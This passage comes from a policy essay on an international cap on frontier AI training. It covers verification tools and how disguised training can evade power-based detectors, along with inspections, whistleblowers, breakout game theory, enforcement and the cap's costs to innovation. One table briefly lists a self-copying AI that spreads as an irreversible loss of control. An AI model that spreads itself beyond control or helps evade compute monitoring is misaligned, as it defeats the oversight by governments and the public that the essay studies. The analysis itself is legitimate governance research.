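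Shavit acknowledges gaps in the scheme. Many older chips lack the necessary security features. AI chips also run climate models and other software that has no weights to copy, and in 2023 there was no simple way to prove that a chip was doing such work. Some chips would have to be exempt until a simple method existed.

### What researchers have built since

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) divides the problem into four claims that a government would have to check: that the developer's account of how it trained and ran its models is true, that those models pass the required tests, that the declared data centres did no other large-scale work, and that no hidden data centres exist. A cheater would fake whichever claim was easiest, so even perfect checks on declared chips would achieve little if hidden chips were easy to run.

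They then described six layers of evidence that could each cover all four claims. One uses security features inside the chips, and another intercepts the data that chips send each other. A third uses sensors such as power meters, together with partial reruns of declared work. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence services. If the layers are independent, three that would each miss a violation half the time would together miss it one time in eight. But Baker and colleagues expect that developers could get around the three technical layers until much more research is done, and that the layers that depend on people are closest to ready.

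Researchers have since tested several of the sensors. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, taught a program to recognise training from readings that the chips already produce, such as power and temperature. The program was right 98.2% of the time on average, but it caught only 43% of cases when training was disguised in the way that was hardest to detect. A more basic weakness is that the operator's own software reports the readings and could replay old ones from permitted work.

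Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that weakness by clamping an outside probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. Five seconds of readings were enough to separate training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Training stands out largely because the chip's power use changes when it updates the weights. They also tried four ways of disguising training as inference, which slowed the training by 28% to 69%. With an extra rule for the hardest case, the detector still caught at least 98% of disguised training. These results are impressive, but they come from a single chip, and a determined government would invent other disguises. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) applies similar measurements to the narrower problem of checking whether a chip is doing the work its operator declared.

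A probe on every chip would be expensive, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham's *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests whether training can be detected from the power supply of a whole data centre. About once a second, the chips in a large run switch from calculating at high power to exchanging results at lower power. In simulations, measuring power twice a second detected at least 96% of undisguised runs. The best of eight disguises hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a full day the method still detected at least 87% of disguised runs. In small experiments, that disguise also raised the compute needed for the same result by 93% to 267%.

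Nobody has tried the method on a real data centre full of AI chips, and other work with a similar rhythm also triggers it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) makes the related point that power readings alone cannot distinguish training from climate simulation or financial modelling. The day-long test has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, so daily tests at 1,000 data centres would produce about one false alarm a day. Inspectors already on site could probably handle that, but a system that relied on sending teams from abroad could not.

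| Tool | Stage at the end of 2026 | Who controls the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | In use | Any country or firm with access to them |
| Sales and ownership records | In use, but incomplete | Chipmakers and sellers |
| Chips' own readings | Tested on real chips | The operator |
| Probe on a chip's power cables | Laboratory prototype | The inspector |
| Power meter for a whole site | Simulated | The inspector |
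| Weight copies with training records | Proposal | The developer, subject to spot checks |
| Interviews and whistleblowing | Established in other fields | Staff |

With all the electronic tools, neither side will trust a device the other has built. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses this by proposing a way to record everything that enters or leaves a cluster without a processor that both sides have to trust, although it doesn't cover undeclared chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would build limits into the chips themselves, but it also acknowledges that such hardware is not ready to deploy.

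Since the tools are immature, the draft agreement would start with inspectors on site. A run between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP could begin only after both American and Chinese inspectors had approved it in writing. They would also monitor what the chips did afterwards. If they could not verify that particular chips were doing permitted work, the owner would have to switch those chips off. This rule matters more than any sensor because the owner, rather than the inspector, bears the consequences of uncertainty.

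### Challenge inspections, staff and intelligence services

Inspectors need a separate way to get into undeclared sites. Under the draft, any member country could request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site. If the council agreed, the host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and officials could meanwhile search people and vehicles leaving it. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

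The council can approve an inspection only by consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it. The veto probably makes the agreement easier for both countries to sign, but it also means that each would learn about the other's secret sites mainly from its own spies. Baker and colleagues point out that governments can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as they do with nuclear inspections, but a refusal is weaker evidence than finding the chips.

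People who work on a forbidden project know things about it that satellites can't detect. The draft would let them report in confidence, void any contract that forbade them to, and offer asylum to them and their families. American and Chinese officials could also interview researchers and track where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to frontier work. If several of them left their jobs in the same month and stopped publishing, an intelligence service would have reason to investigate.

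This evidence is more likely to expose a large secret project than a small one. A hidden data centre with 100,000 chips needs builders, electricians and suppliers, any of whom might talk, but ten loyal people with a small cluster may never be found. Intelligence services can follow both kinds of project without the host country's permission, but they often can't show their evidence to other countries without revealing how they got it.

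### Why use is harder to verify than training

The same 16 chips that would take 1,000 years to repeat Grok 4's training could run a stronger model today. Under the draft's limits, an unmonitored site may have up to 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes 1,000 gigabytes and would fit. If a long answer takes $10^{16}$ operations, the illustrative figure used earlier, and the chips run at a tenth of full speed, the site could produce about 27,000 such answers a day, which is plenty for a trading desk or a lobbying campaign.

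Training and use therefore leave very different evidence. Inspectors have weeks or months to find a training run before it produces anything useful, whereas each answer from a finished model is useful at once. Shavit concedes that people could copy finished weights undetectably and run them on consumer hardware. Shavit says policing this would require surveillance of personal computers, and rejects that on ethical grounds. Scher and colleagues also consider it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than that nobody is misusing an existing one.

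Their draft mostly avoids the problem because it would stop training before any model became dangerous to use. They wrote that, as of August 2025, AI models did not seem capable enough to substantially advance AI development just by running. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest this is no longer true, so counting chips would not be enough for a cap that began now.

To verify a rule on internal use, such as Patel's or Brinton's, inspectors would rely mainly on the company's own logs. Each time someone loaded an unreleased model, the system would record who did it, on which chips, for what job and for how long. Inspectors could check that the logged jobs added up to all the chip time in the data centre, but the check would have to be extremely precise. If a company with 500,000 H100s accounted for 99% of its chip time, the missing 1% would equal 5,000 chips running full-time, which is more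 than 300 times the limit for an unmonitored site.

Even a complete log doesn't show what an answer was used for. An entry might show that a finance employee sent an unreleased model 400 requests on a Tuesday, but somebody would have to read the requests to know whether they were about next year's budget or a rival's weaknesses. Embedded evaluators like those in Amodei's third principle could read samples, ask the employee about them, and notice when a team's work improved faster than it could have with the public model alone. Evaluators would be most useful against large, routine violations. A company could hardly hide hundreds of its researchers using a forbidden model every day, but an executive who asked it for advice once a week might escape notice.

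Logs and evaluators would not help if somebody copied the weights to an unmonitored site. The best countermeasure is to encrypt the weights so that only monitored chips can use them. Baker and colleagues think that security features inside chips, or devices that intercept the traffic between them, might eventually make this verifiable even for small-scale use, but both need more research. Until then, a rule on internal use would deter companies with many employees and a lot to lose, but would do much less against a small group that already had the weights.

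The boundary between training and use is also becoming less clear, because a model spends much of its reinforcement learning producing answers, which is inference. The draft agreement would let inspectors limit the speed of the connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections than inference does. This limit would probably be less effective against reinforcement learning, since it consists largely of inference.

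### Secrets and privacy

Under the draft, a developer would have to show inspectors all the code and data for any run above $10^{22}$ FLOP. The technical body would pass everything it learned to the American and Chinese governments. Inspectors could not take copies, and the site would log what they looked at, but an expert can still remember an idea. A method that makes training several times as efficient may fit in one sentence, and leaking it would also weaken the compute limit.

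Shavit's scheme would reveal much less. Inspectors would see only codes that nobody could use to reconstruct the weights, and the data would stay hidden during the rerun. An owner who did not want visitors could remove the storage from the selected chips and send them to a neutral site. Baker and colleagues suggest small computing clusters that both sides guard, where a program would examine the secret material and report only whether it complied. These arrangements would protect trade secrets better than human inspection, but they would take years to build, while inspectors could start at once.

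Sensors also pose a privacy risk, because an inspector could use a probe to spy. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work in which researchers used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and weights, and reconstructed users' text from signals inside some models. A probe that takes readings less often would presumably leak less, and it might still be accurate enough, since Gargiulo and Kulp's detector lost little accuracy when they cut the number of readings 256-fold. A meter for the whole building, which takes a few readings a second, should be safer still.

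Military and intelligence agencies would object most strongly. The draft would let their data centres have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. That may be the only way to get them to agree, but it makes inspection lightest where a government could gain the most from a secret model.

Monitoring could also give its operators too much power. The draft allows the council to disable chips remotely, and it would have governments follow the careers of thousands of researchers who have done nothing wrong. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any remote shutdown and would limit monitoring to large-scale computing. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is riskier, because a handful of people at one company might come to control a superintelligence. That comparison is fair for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who doubts it would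 be accepting permanent surveillance to prevent a private lead of a few months.

Inspectors could use the code calculated from the public advisor's weights to confirm that its data centres are running the approved model, without reading anyone's questions. But enforcing a rule on what private companies may use their models for would require somebody to read at least some of the requests.

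## Enforcing the cap against those who gain by breaking it

Inspectors can find a forbidden model too late. If its owner has already used it to build a better model or win a cyber conflict, shutting it down does not undo the advantage. Enforcing the cap therefore requires someone who can respond in time and a penalty that outweighs what the violator hoped to gain.

### Why the prize grows under a cap

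Suppose a secret project improves its AI by 29 points a year on Anthropic's index, the recent pace of the frontier. In an open race its rivals improve just as fast, so it gains nothing on them. If a cap holds everyone else at the level of the public advisor, the project is 14.5 points ahead of the whole world after six months and 29 points ahead after a year. A project that improves at rate $v$ while everyone else improves at rate $u$ gains a lead over $t$ years of

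$$(v - u)\,t,$$

and a fixed cap that everyone else obeys sets $u$ to zero.

The public advisor also helps violators. When it is as capable as the cap allows, every government and company already has a research assistant at that level, so a violator does not have to catch up with anyone before exceeding the cap. Its progress will probably slow after that, because it will have no more advanced developer to copy.

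The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts illustrative numbers on the choice facing two rival countries that have agreed to pause. Each gets 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that breaks out unanswered gets 3.2, and the one left waiting gets 0.6. If the rival catches a breach in time and restarts its own programme, both are back in the race at 1.0. A breach therefore stops paying when the chance of being caught in time reaches

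$$\frac{3.2 - 2.5}{3.2 - 1.0} \approx 32\%.$$

Even at this level of monitoring, which looks easy to achieve, a government that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. The required chance also rises with the value of an unanswered breach, and would be 72% if that value were 6.4 instead of 3.2. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so these percentages show how the incentive works but do not predict how real governments would behave.

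### A breakout example

A response works only if the time to detect the breach, $D$, and the time to act on it, $\ell$, add up to less than the time $W$ that the violator needs to gain a useful lead:

$$D + \ell < W.$$

In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind a paused leader and needs twelve months to catch up. It takes this long because 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. A cap tied to a universal advisor removes this delay, because everyone starts level and any breach immediately puts the violator ahead. The danger of a breach then depends on how big a lead has to be before it is decisive.

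Gan has a formula for rivals who are level. Suppose a decisive lead is as much progress as an unrestricted developer would have made in the first 12 months after the cap began. Suppose also that computing power doubles every six months and that research speeds up with its square root. A secret programme that starts $d$ months after the cap began then needs

$$W = 12\log_2\left(1 + 2^{-d/12}\right)\ \text{months}.$$

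The time shrinks because chips keep accumulating while capability stays the same. For the table, we assume that inspectors have the same chance of finding a breach each month and take six months on average, and that governments take two more months to confirm the evidence and respond.

| Breach starts | Time to a decisive lead | Time left for detection | Chance of a response in time |
|---|---|---|---|
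| When the cap begins | 12.0 months | 10.0 months | 81% |
| After 1 year | 7.0 months | 5.0 months | 57% |
| After 2 years | 3.9 months | 1.9 months | 27% |
| After 3 years | 2.0 months | About a day | Under 1% |

With Gan's original payoffs, cheating becomes worthwhile after about 22 months, when the chance of a timely response falls below 32%. Governments could hire more inspectors, but in Gan's example they stop cooperating after about 12 months because the monitoring they would need costs more than either government gains from the agreement. If a lead of six months' progress is decisive, they never agree.

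The example is pessimistic in giving the secret programme as much computing power as an open one would have, because hiding that many chips would be very hard. With a quarter of the chips, research would go half as fast, and a decisive lead would take 19 months at the start of the cap and 7 months after two years. Limiting the number of chips in the world would also help, because chip growth is what shortens the time in this model. Better training methods, which the formula leaves out, would shorten it further. A cap that only forbids large training runs and lets chip stocks double every six months will get harder to enforce every year.

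### A company, an outside state and a secret state programme

A licensed company that breaks the cap gains a better research tool and better private advice, but it is the easiest violator to deter. Inspectors may already be in its data centre, any of its staff can report it, and its government can cut the power within days without consulting another country. If the company earns most of its money by selling the permitted model, it also risks that whole business for a secret advantage.

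Deterrence works less well when the company has allies in government. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint and perhaps to use their models for propaganda. He cites an AI company that apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit critics. A government may also secretly want its own company to get ahead, in which case the licence will not stop the company.

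A state outside the agreement can exceed the cap without breaking a promise, which gives it a chance to overtake the members. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines a country far behind the frontier that buys enough chips for a training run at the legal limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. The members could respond by raising their own limit, so a single outsider could end the cap for everyone. But most countries depend on imported chips, and the members could refuse to sell chips to any country that stays outside the agreement.

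The cap is hardest to enforce against a member state's own classified programme. The state would gain an advantage over rivals that trust the agreement, and it controls the secrecy laws, the military sites and often the inspectors' visas. *The Closing Window* warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand, and might keep inspectors out of military data centres and classified research whether or not they were hiding anything. Since an honest government can't easily prove that it has no secret programme, its rivals may start their own in case it does. After signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, the Soviet Union ran a secret bioweapons programme with tens of thousands of staff, and Western governments learned its true scale only from defectors.

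The main deterrent for a member state is the threat that its rivals will abandon the cap too. Gan points out that this threat has to be believable. In the most dangerous version of the model, racing from the start of the pause carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, and the leader would rather let a cheater win than restart the race, so no amount of monitoring deters a breach. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research has made a race more survivable.

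### Access in exchange for restraint

Enforcement depends on rewards as well as punishment. The public advisor could be one such reward, since it would give everyone in a country that accepts the cap an AI as good as anyone may lawfully have.

Forethought's plan for an international project includes an exchange of this kind. Countries that stop frontier training get cheap access to some models and may trade in AI products. Members refuse all AI-related trade with countries that continue frontier training, and some supplier countries might also promise not to sell to them.

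The value of this offer depends on what a country could build by itself. A country with no frontier developer would gain a great deal from the advisor and give up almost nothing, because it could not have built the AI that the cap forbids. It would probably accept, but that would do little to protect the cap.

China would give up much more. Finke puts it about seven months behind the United States, or about 17 points at the recent pace of 29 points a year. Access to an advisor at the American level would be valuable to China at first. But under a fixed cap the advisor would not improve. If China stayed outside and kept up that pace, its own models would match the advisor in seven months (or in about a year, if progress slowed as in Gan's example), and access would then be worth nothing to China. An advisor that improved every year would keep its value for longer, though each improvement would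 also raise the level that a violator starts from.

The United States would gain even less from access, since American companies would probably have built the model. Its reason to accept a cap is that China would accept one too. Access could bring most of the world into an agreement, but the two countries that matter most would each have to join in order to limit the other.

### The nuclear bargain

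The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, is the obvious comparison. Most members give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, they get a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the five recognised nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament. Nearly every country has joined, but India, Israel and Pakistan never did.

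Finke argues that countries accepted these unprecedented inspections because they thought nuclear war an unacceptable danger. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis would lead to nuclear war at a third or more. Governments that feared AI in the same way might accept a cap with similar inspections. They seem less likely to open their military sites to inspectors just to ensure that everyone gets equally good legal advice.

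A cap could be fairer than the NPT in one way. The five nuclear powers still have their weapons, and other members have complained about it for decades. If the cap is set at the public advisor's level and no developer is exempt, the strongest countries live under the same limit as the weakest. Exempting a developer would cause the same complaint again, especially if the developer's leading member could use the models it withheld from everyone else.

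The reward can also help a country to cheat. A civilian nuclear programme gives a country trained engineers and sometimes material it can use for weapons, and an advisor good at AI research would likewise help a government that planned to build a forbidden model. Remote access is safer than published weights because the operator can end it, but the country could still train its own model on the answers it had saved.

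Both bargains need rules for leaving. The NPT lets a member withdraw if it gives notice and explains the extraordinary events behind its decision. North Korea did so, though Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. For AI, Finke recommends four months' notice, based on the fastest data-centre construction. In a sample of 86 international agreements, about 70% require longer notice. In the breakout example, a full-scale programme that starts after two years needs just under four months to gain a decisive lead. If the leaver honoured the notice period, the other members would therefore have roughly eight months from the day of the notice, and they would have to start preparing immediately.

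### When the penalty is losing access

If access to the advisor is the reward for accepting the cap, the natural penalty for breaking the cap is to withdraw that access, but then the advisor would no longer be universal.

Suppose a government secretly trains a model above the ceiling, and the operator responds by blocking everyone in the country. The officials who ordered the breach still have their secret model, but a woman contesting the state's seizure of her house no longer has an advisor. The penalty has widened the gap between rulers and ruled where a counterweight was most needed. It also breaks two of the conditions for a floor: that access doesn't depend on nationality, and that nobody loses it without due process.

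The operator could try to punish the state while sparing its people. Each person would keep an ordinary allowance, but the government would lose its bulk capacity, its share of any profits and its right to trade in AI. Financial sanctions often exempt food and medicine for the same reason. But a government can collect its citizens' accounts. A $20 plan used to its limit provides about one two-hundredth of what OpenAI's median researcher uses, so 200,000 accounts would equip 1,000 researchers at that level. The operator could watch for accounts that suddenly worked together and make the public version refuse frontier AI research. Even then, a government might block the service at the border.

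Even so, the exemption seems worth keeping. A state that can build a forbidden model has its own researchers and chips, and would miss the public service much less than its people would. Withdrawing personal access would therefore do a lot of harm and deter the state very little. Since people would have the basic allowance whatever their government did, the reward for restraint has to come from the extras, which are more capacity, local data centres, profits and trade.

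### Chip supply and the remote-access rule

The United States already has some power to enforce a cap on others because its companies and allies control most of the supply of AI chips. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. A shortage of high-speed memory accounts for much of the gap, and smuggling would not close it. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-speed memory in 2028 as it gets at home, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

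In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used the cooling equipment visible in satellite images to estimate the power capacity of Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. They conclude that the working buildings hold the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The site is probably one of the largest in China, but it has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and Cottier and Bye expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028.

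Seven percent of Colossus 2 is still enough to break a cap. Under the assumptions used earlier for hidden sites, 81,000 H100s could match Grok 4's training compute in two and a half to five months, depending on the number format. The chip gap does limit how many experiments China can run and how far past a cap it could get. The gap may also narrow. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer chips at a site it is building.

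Chinese companies have also rented American chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents a new rule, which took effect on 19 November, as a way to stop them from using foreign data centres to get around existing export restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a seller needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. Data centres that already do this have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

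"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Those chips could reach MIRI's proposed limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP in about 15 days but would need about 21 years to match Grok 4. The threshold is therefore low enough to obstruct frontier training but too high to enforce a strict cap. The regulators add up the capacity of linked data centres, which makes it harder to split a large run across sites.

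The rule works a little like a ceiling for Chinese companies but doesn't limit what American companies may build, so Beijing is unlikely to see it as a step towards mutual restraint. In the September essay in which he called for slower AI development, Amodei also asked Washington to withhold chips and chipmaking equipment from China. China's commerce ministry responded with hostility, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. To get a joint cap, the American government might have to offer to relax these controls in return for inspections. It would then be giving up its best means of enforcement before it knew whether the inspections worked.

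### Whether America could slow down alone

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) disagrees with Amodei on this point, speaking for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland reads Amodei as believing that a domestic slowdown could make the risks very small, but acknowledges that Amodei "doesn't explicitly say this". The AI Futures Project thinks that safety would require many years of slowdown and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. It would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

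Amodei's essays include a role for China. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, makes coordination with authoritarian governments the third step of the plan, "to the extent this is possible", and stresses that compliance is hard to verify. In November Amodei again proposed this coordination alongside export controls and welcomed a new US–China hotline for reporting AI incidents. But Amodei still rejects a pause.

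Gan's model suggests that each side is right about a different policy. A leader that slows down without stopping stays ahead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, which in the model runs at about 13% of the leader's full speed. The United States could therefore slow down a lot by itself and keep a shrinking lead. On a fixed cap, Lifland's argument is stronger, because a cap stops the leader completely, and in the model a follower six months behind then catches up within a year. If only America had a cap, Americans would soon have a public advisor weaker than the best foreign models, and premise 4 would be false again.

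Slowing down can also backfire if rivals don't slow down too. In Gan's simulations, a monthly limit on the leader's risk raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%, because it slows the leader most at the most dangerous stage and gives an unrestrained follower time to catch up. The figures come from an invented scenario, but the mechanism is plausible.

### What governments could not undo

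*The Closing Window* examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later wanted to. It identifies 15 pathways in four groups and describes five as almost impossible to reverse.

| Group | What could happen | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Governments lose track of old or new chips, or someone defeats the monitoring | None |
| Training thresholds | Developers train across small sites, methods improve, new kinds of AI appear, or limits on research fail | Better methods, and new kinds of AI or gains from longer runs |
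| Dangerous models | A developer creates one, its weights get out, or an AI that can run and copy itself spreads | All three |
| Politics | Society comes to depend on AI, companies gain influence, states refuse inspection, threats lose credibility, or alliances change | None |

The pathways also make each other more likely. If states refuse inspections, for example, someone may train a dangerous model undetected, and Barnett notes that nobody knows how to prove that such a model has been deleted. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, and ordinary training leaves copies on many chips. A developer could destroy every copy and still be unable to convince its rivals. The same problem applies to any model above a legal cap, dangerous or not.

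Barnett reasonably counts weak deterrence among the reversible problems, since governments can make new threats and hire new inspectors. But a single successful breach while deterrence is weak can produce a model that nobody can withdraw. Penalties after training are therefore much less useful than the power to stop a training run before it finishes. Barnett adds that there may be no clear warning before a point of no return, and recommends tracking chips and keeping their supply concentrated now, before governments decide whether they want a cap.

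### Sanctions, chip denial and force

Sanctions carry the least risk of war, and they suit a company or a middle-sized country that depends on trade. But they take months or years to hurt, and in the breakout example a response two years into the cap has to come within four months. Finke expects great powers to face only minor material penalties, so they would comply mainly to protect their reputation. Reputation matters to a state that still gains from trade, but a state whose secret AI was good enough might not need trade. Finke also describes a stronger arrangement in which members hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can halt it by withholding them. This would work much faster than sanctions, though a member could also use its key as blackmail in an unrelated dispute.

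Chip denial works slowly because the chips a country already has keep running. In Gan's example, cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter adds only 1.5 months to the 12 it needs to catch up, while halving what it learns from the leader adds 2.9 months. A public advisor would make that learning harder to limit, because it would give everyone an excellent model to learn from. Chip denial also gives the target a reason to build its own factories. And it leaves China with less to lose from a war over Taiwan, where TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, because China would already be unable to buy the chips that a war would cut off.

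Governments could threaten force in extreme cases, and *The Closing Window* compares this to the most drastic efforts to stop nuclear proliferation. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger secret weapons programme. A strike on a data centre might delay a training run, but it could not destroy copies of the weights stored elsewhere. A strike on China or the United States could start a nuclear war, possibly over a mistaken power reading or satellite image. Countries that expected strikes would have reason to bury their data centres and hide them better.

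Barnett argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably be worried enough to enforce the agreement. That is believable when they fear extinction, but much less so when the cap exists to keep advice equal, since no reasonable leader would bomb a nuclear power for giving its trade negotiators a more capable AI. A cap adopted for equality should therefore not depend on military threats.

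The members could instead keep a tested model above the ceiling in a sealed data centre and release it to everyone as soon as they confirmed a breach. The violator would lose much of its lead without anyone attacking it. In the breakout example, if this cut the response time from two months to one week, the chance of responding in time after two years would rise from 27% to about 45%. But whoever guarded the reserve model could be tempted to use it. The members would also have to be sure that the model was safe for everyone to have, and the public would then want to know why it couldn't have the model before a breach.

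## What a cap costs in innovation and competition

The most visible loss under a cap is a tested model that sits unused in a sealed data centre, because people can see which benefits they are waiting for. Other losses are harder to see. Some research would never happen, because nobody would know it was worth trying. Investors would stop funding models that nobody could legally sell. If only one developer or a few licensees remained, customers would lose the lower prices and better service that competition brings.

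### Two discoveries by unreleased models

On 18 October an unreleased OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. The idea is roughly that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time, so they focus much less at a typical moment than at the worst one. 杨 (2026) explains in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* that the proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture in every dimension. Human mathematicians had proved local smoothing only in two dimensions. OpenAI had a computer-checked version of the proof on 19 October and published both on 26 October.

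A month later, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a type of encryption meant to withstand future quantum computers. Its unreleased Claude models had helped produce the papers. One describes a quantum attack that exploits the algebraic structure in two US standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, finds that the attack falls far short of breaking either standard. Even the weakest versions would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations to break this way. The other papers strengthen the case for unstructured lattices, a less efficient alternative.

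Suppose the law had set a ceiling at the level of the best public model.

| What the ceiling forbids | Local smoothing proof | Lattice findings |
|---|---|---|
| Training a stronger model | No proof until people or a public model find one | No attack and no reassurance until people or a public model find them |
| Using one internally | Forbidden as research, perhaps allowed as a test | Forbidden as research, perhaps allowed as a test or as security work |
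| Selling one | No effect, because OpenAI gave the proof away | No effect, because Anthropic gave the papers away |

A ban on internal use has to let developers test their models, and both companies describe this kind of work as testing. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* argues that the company needs to keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics and other sciences. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, describes the lattice work as part of Anthropic's effort to test what its systems can do. If regulators accepted that description, the ban would not have prevented either result, but a company could then call a trading strategy a test too. Patel's and Brinton's rules would also have allowed both results, since they restrict only AI research.

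Even a ban on training might have cost less than it seems to. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the model solved ten open problems in mathematics. According to *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, two weaker models, Sol and Fable, then proved one of the same results in their ordinary chat windows. Often nobody had asked the older models the right question. (The comparison flatters them a little, because people knew by then which problems a model could solve.)

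A few months' delay would also have mattered little for a conjecture that had been open for 35 years. Mathematicians already have more new results than they can absorb. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 problems in OpenAI's 6 October release alone. *Математичні рішення OpenAI не відповідають галузевим стандартам* (Сизов, 2026) reports that an advisory group of leading mathematicians had asked AI labs to stop testing hard mathematical problems on their own models. OpenAI describes its later manuscripts as "raw research data" in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and has asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them.

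The value of the lattice findings, by contrast, depends on who else might make them. If everyone obeyed the cap, attackers would not have a stronger model either, and most of the need for a warning would disappear. If one government cheated, it could find a practical attack and tell nobody. The value also depends on when the findings are made. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, before any production system was affected. The same discovery ten years later might have forced banks and governments to replace software they already relied on.

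### Research that nobody plans

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof shows how hard it would be to approve research above the cap project by project. According to *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI gave its agents some "easier" problems alongside famous ones. Nearly 100 agents surprised the company by solving one of the easier problems, about fluids without friction, in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, and a group of about 10,000 solved it 88 hours after the effort began. The model had been in training for only four days when the effort began. A regulator would have had to approve work on the easier problem without knowing what it would lead to.

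One result can also make others possible. In October OpenAI disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely accepted assumption about how long certain computing problems must take. By the end of November, CIRG could cite new attacks on structured lattices that used the disproof, separate from the one Anthropic found. A cap that had prevented the disproof would also have prevented these attacks, at least for a while, and nobody would have known to count the missing results as a loss.

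Critics of central control worry most about losing innovation and competition in safety research. Hausenloy and colleagues concede, against their own plan, that many groups with different approaches would probably make AI safe faster than one secret facility. They suggest a network of fewer than ten coordinated labs, each with its own scientific direction, though more sites would be harder to secure. They add that outside researchers might use a shared pool of computing power remotely, under supervision.

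A cap can also leave safety researchers with the wrong models to study. Amodei argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently. He compares studying them for alignment to doing human psychology on bacteria, but calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". This supports spending more time on the models that exist now. But if a cap in 2023 would have come too early, a cap in 2026 might also be too early, and nobody could be sure without building something stronger. A developer exempt from the cap could study stronger models, but there would be fewer independent researchers to notice its mistakes.

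### The price of delay

Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If stronger AI would bring cures sooner, more people will die of disease under a cap, and its supporters have to show that it saves more people than that.

Suppose AI above the cap would prevent $b$ deaths a year, and the cap delays this by $d$ years. The delay then costs $b \times d$ lives. If the cap lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills $H$ people by $\Delta p$, it saves $\Delta p \times H$ lives on average. It saves more lives than it costs when

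$$\Delta p > \frac{b\,d}{H}.$$

The table uses an invented value of 10 million for $b$, about one in six of the deaths in the world each year. The last two columns show how many percentage points of risk each policy would have to remove to break even, first for a catastrophe that kills all 8.2 billion people and then for one that kills 100 million.

| Policy | Delay | Lives lost to delay | Break-even if everyone would die | Break-even if 100 million would die |
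|---|---|---|---|---|
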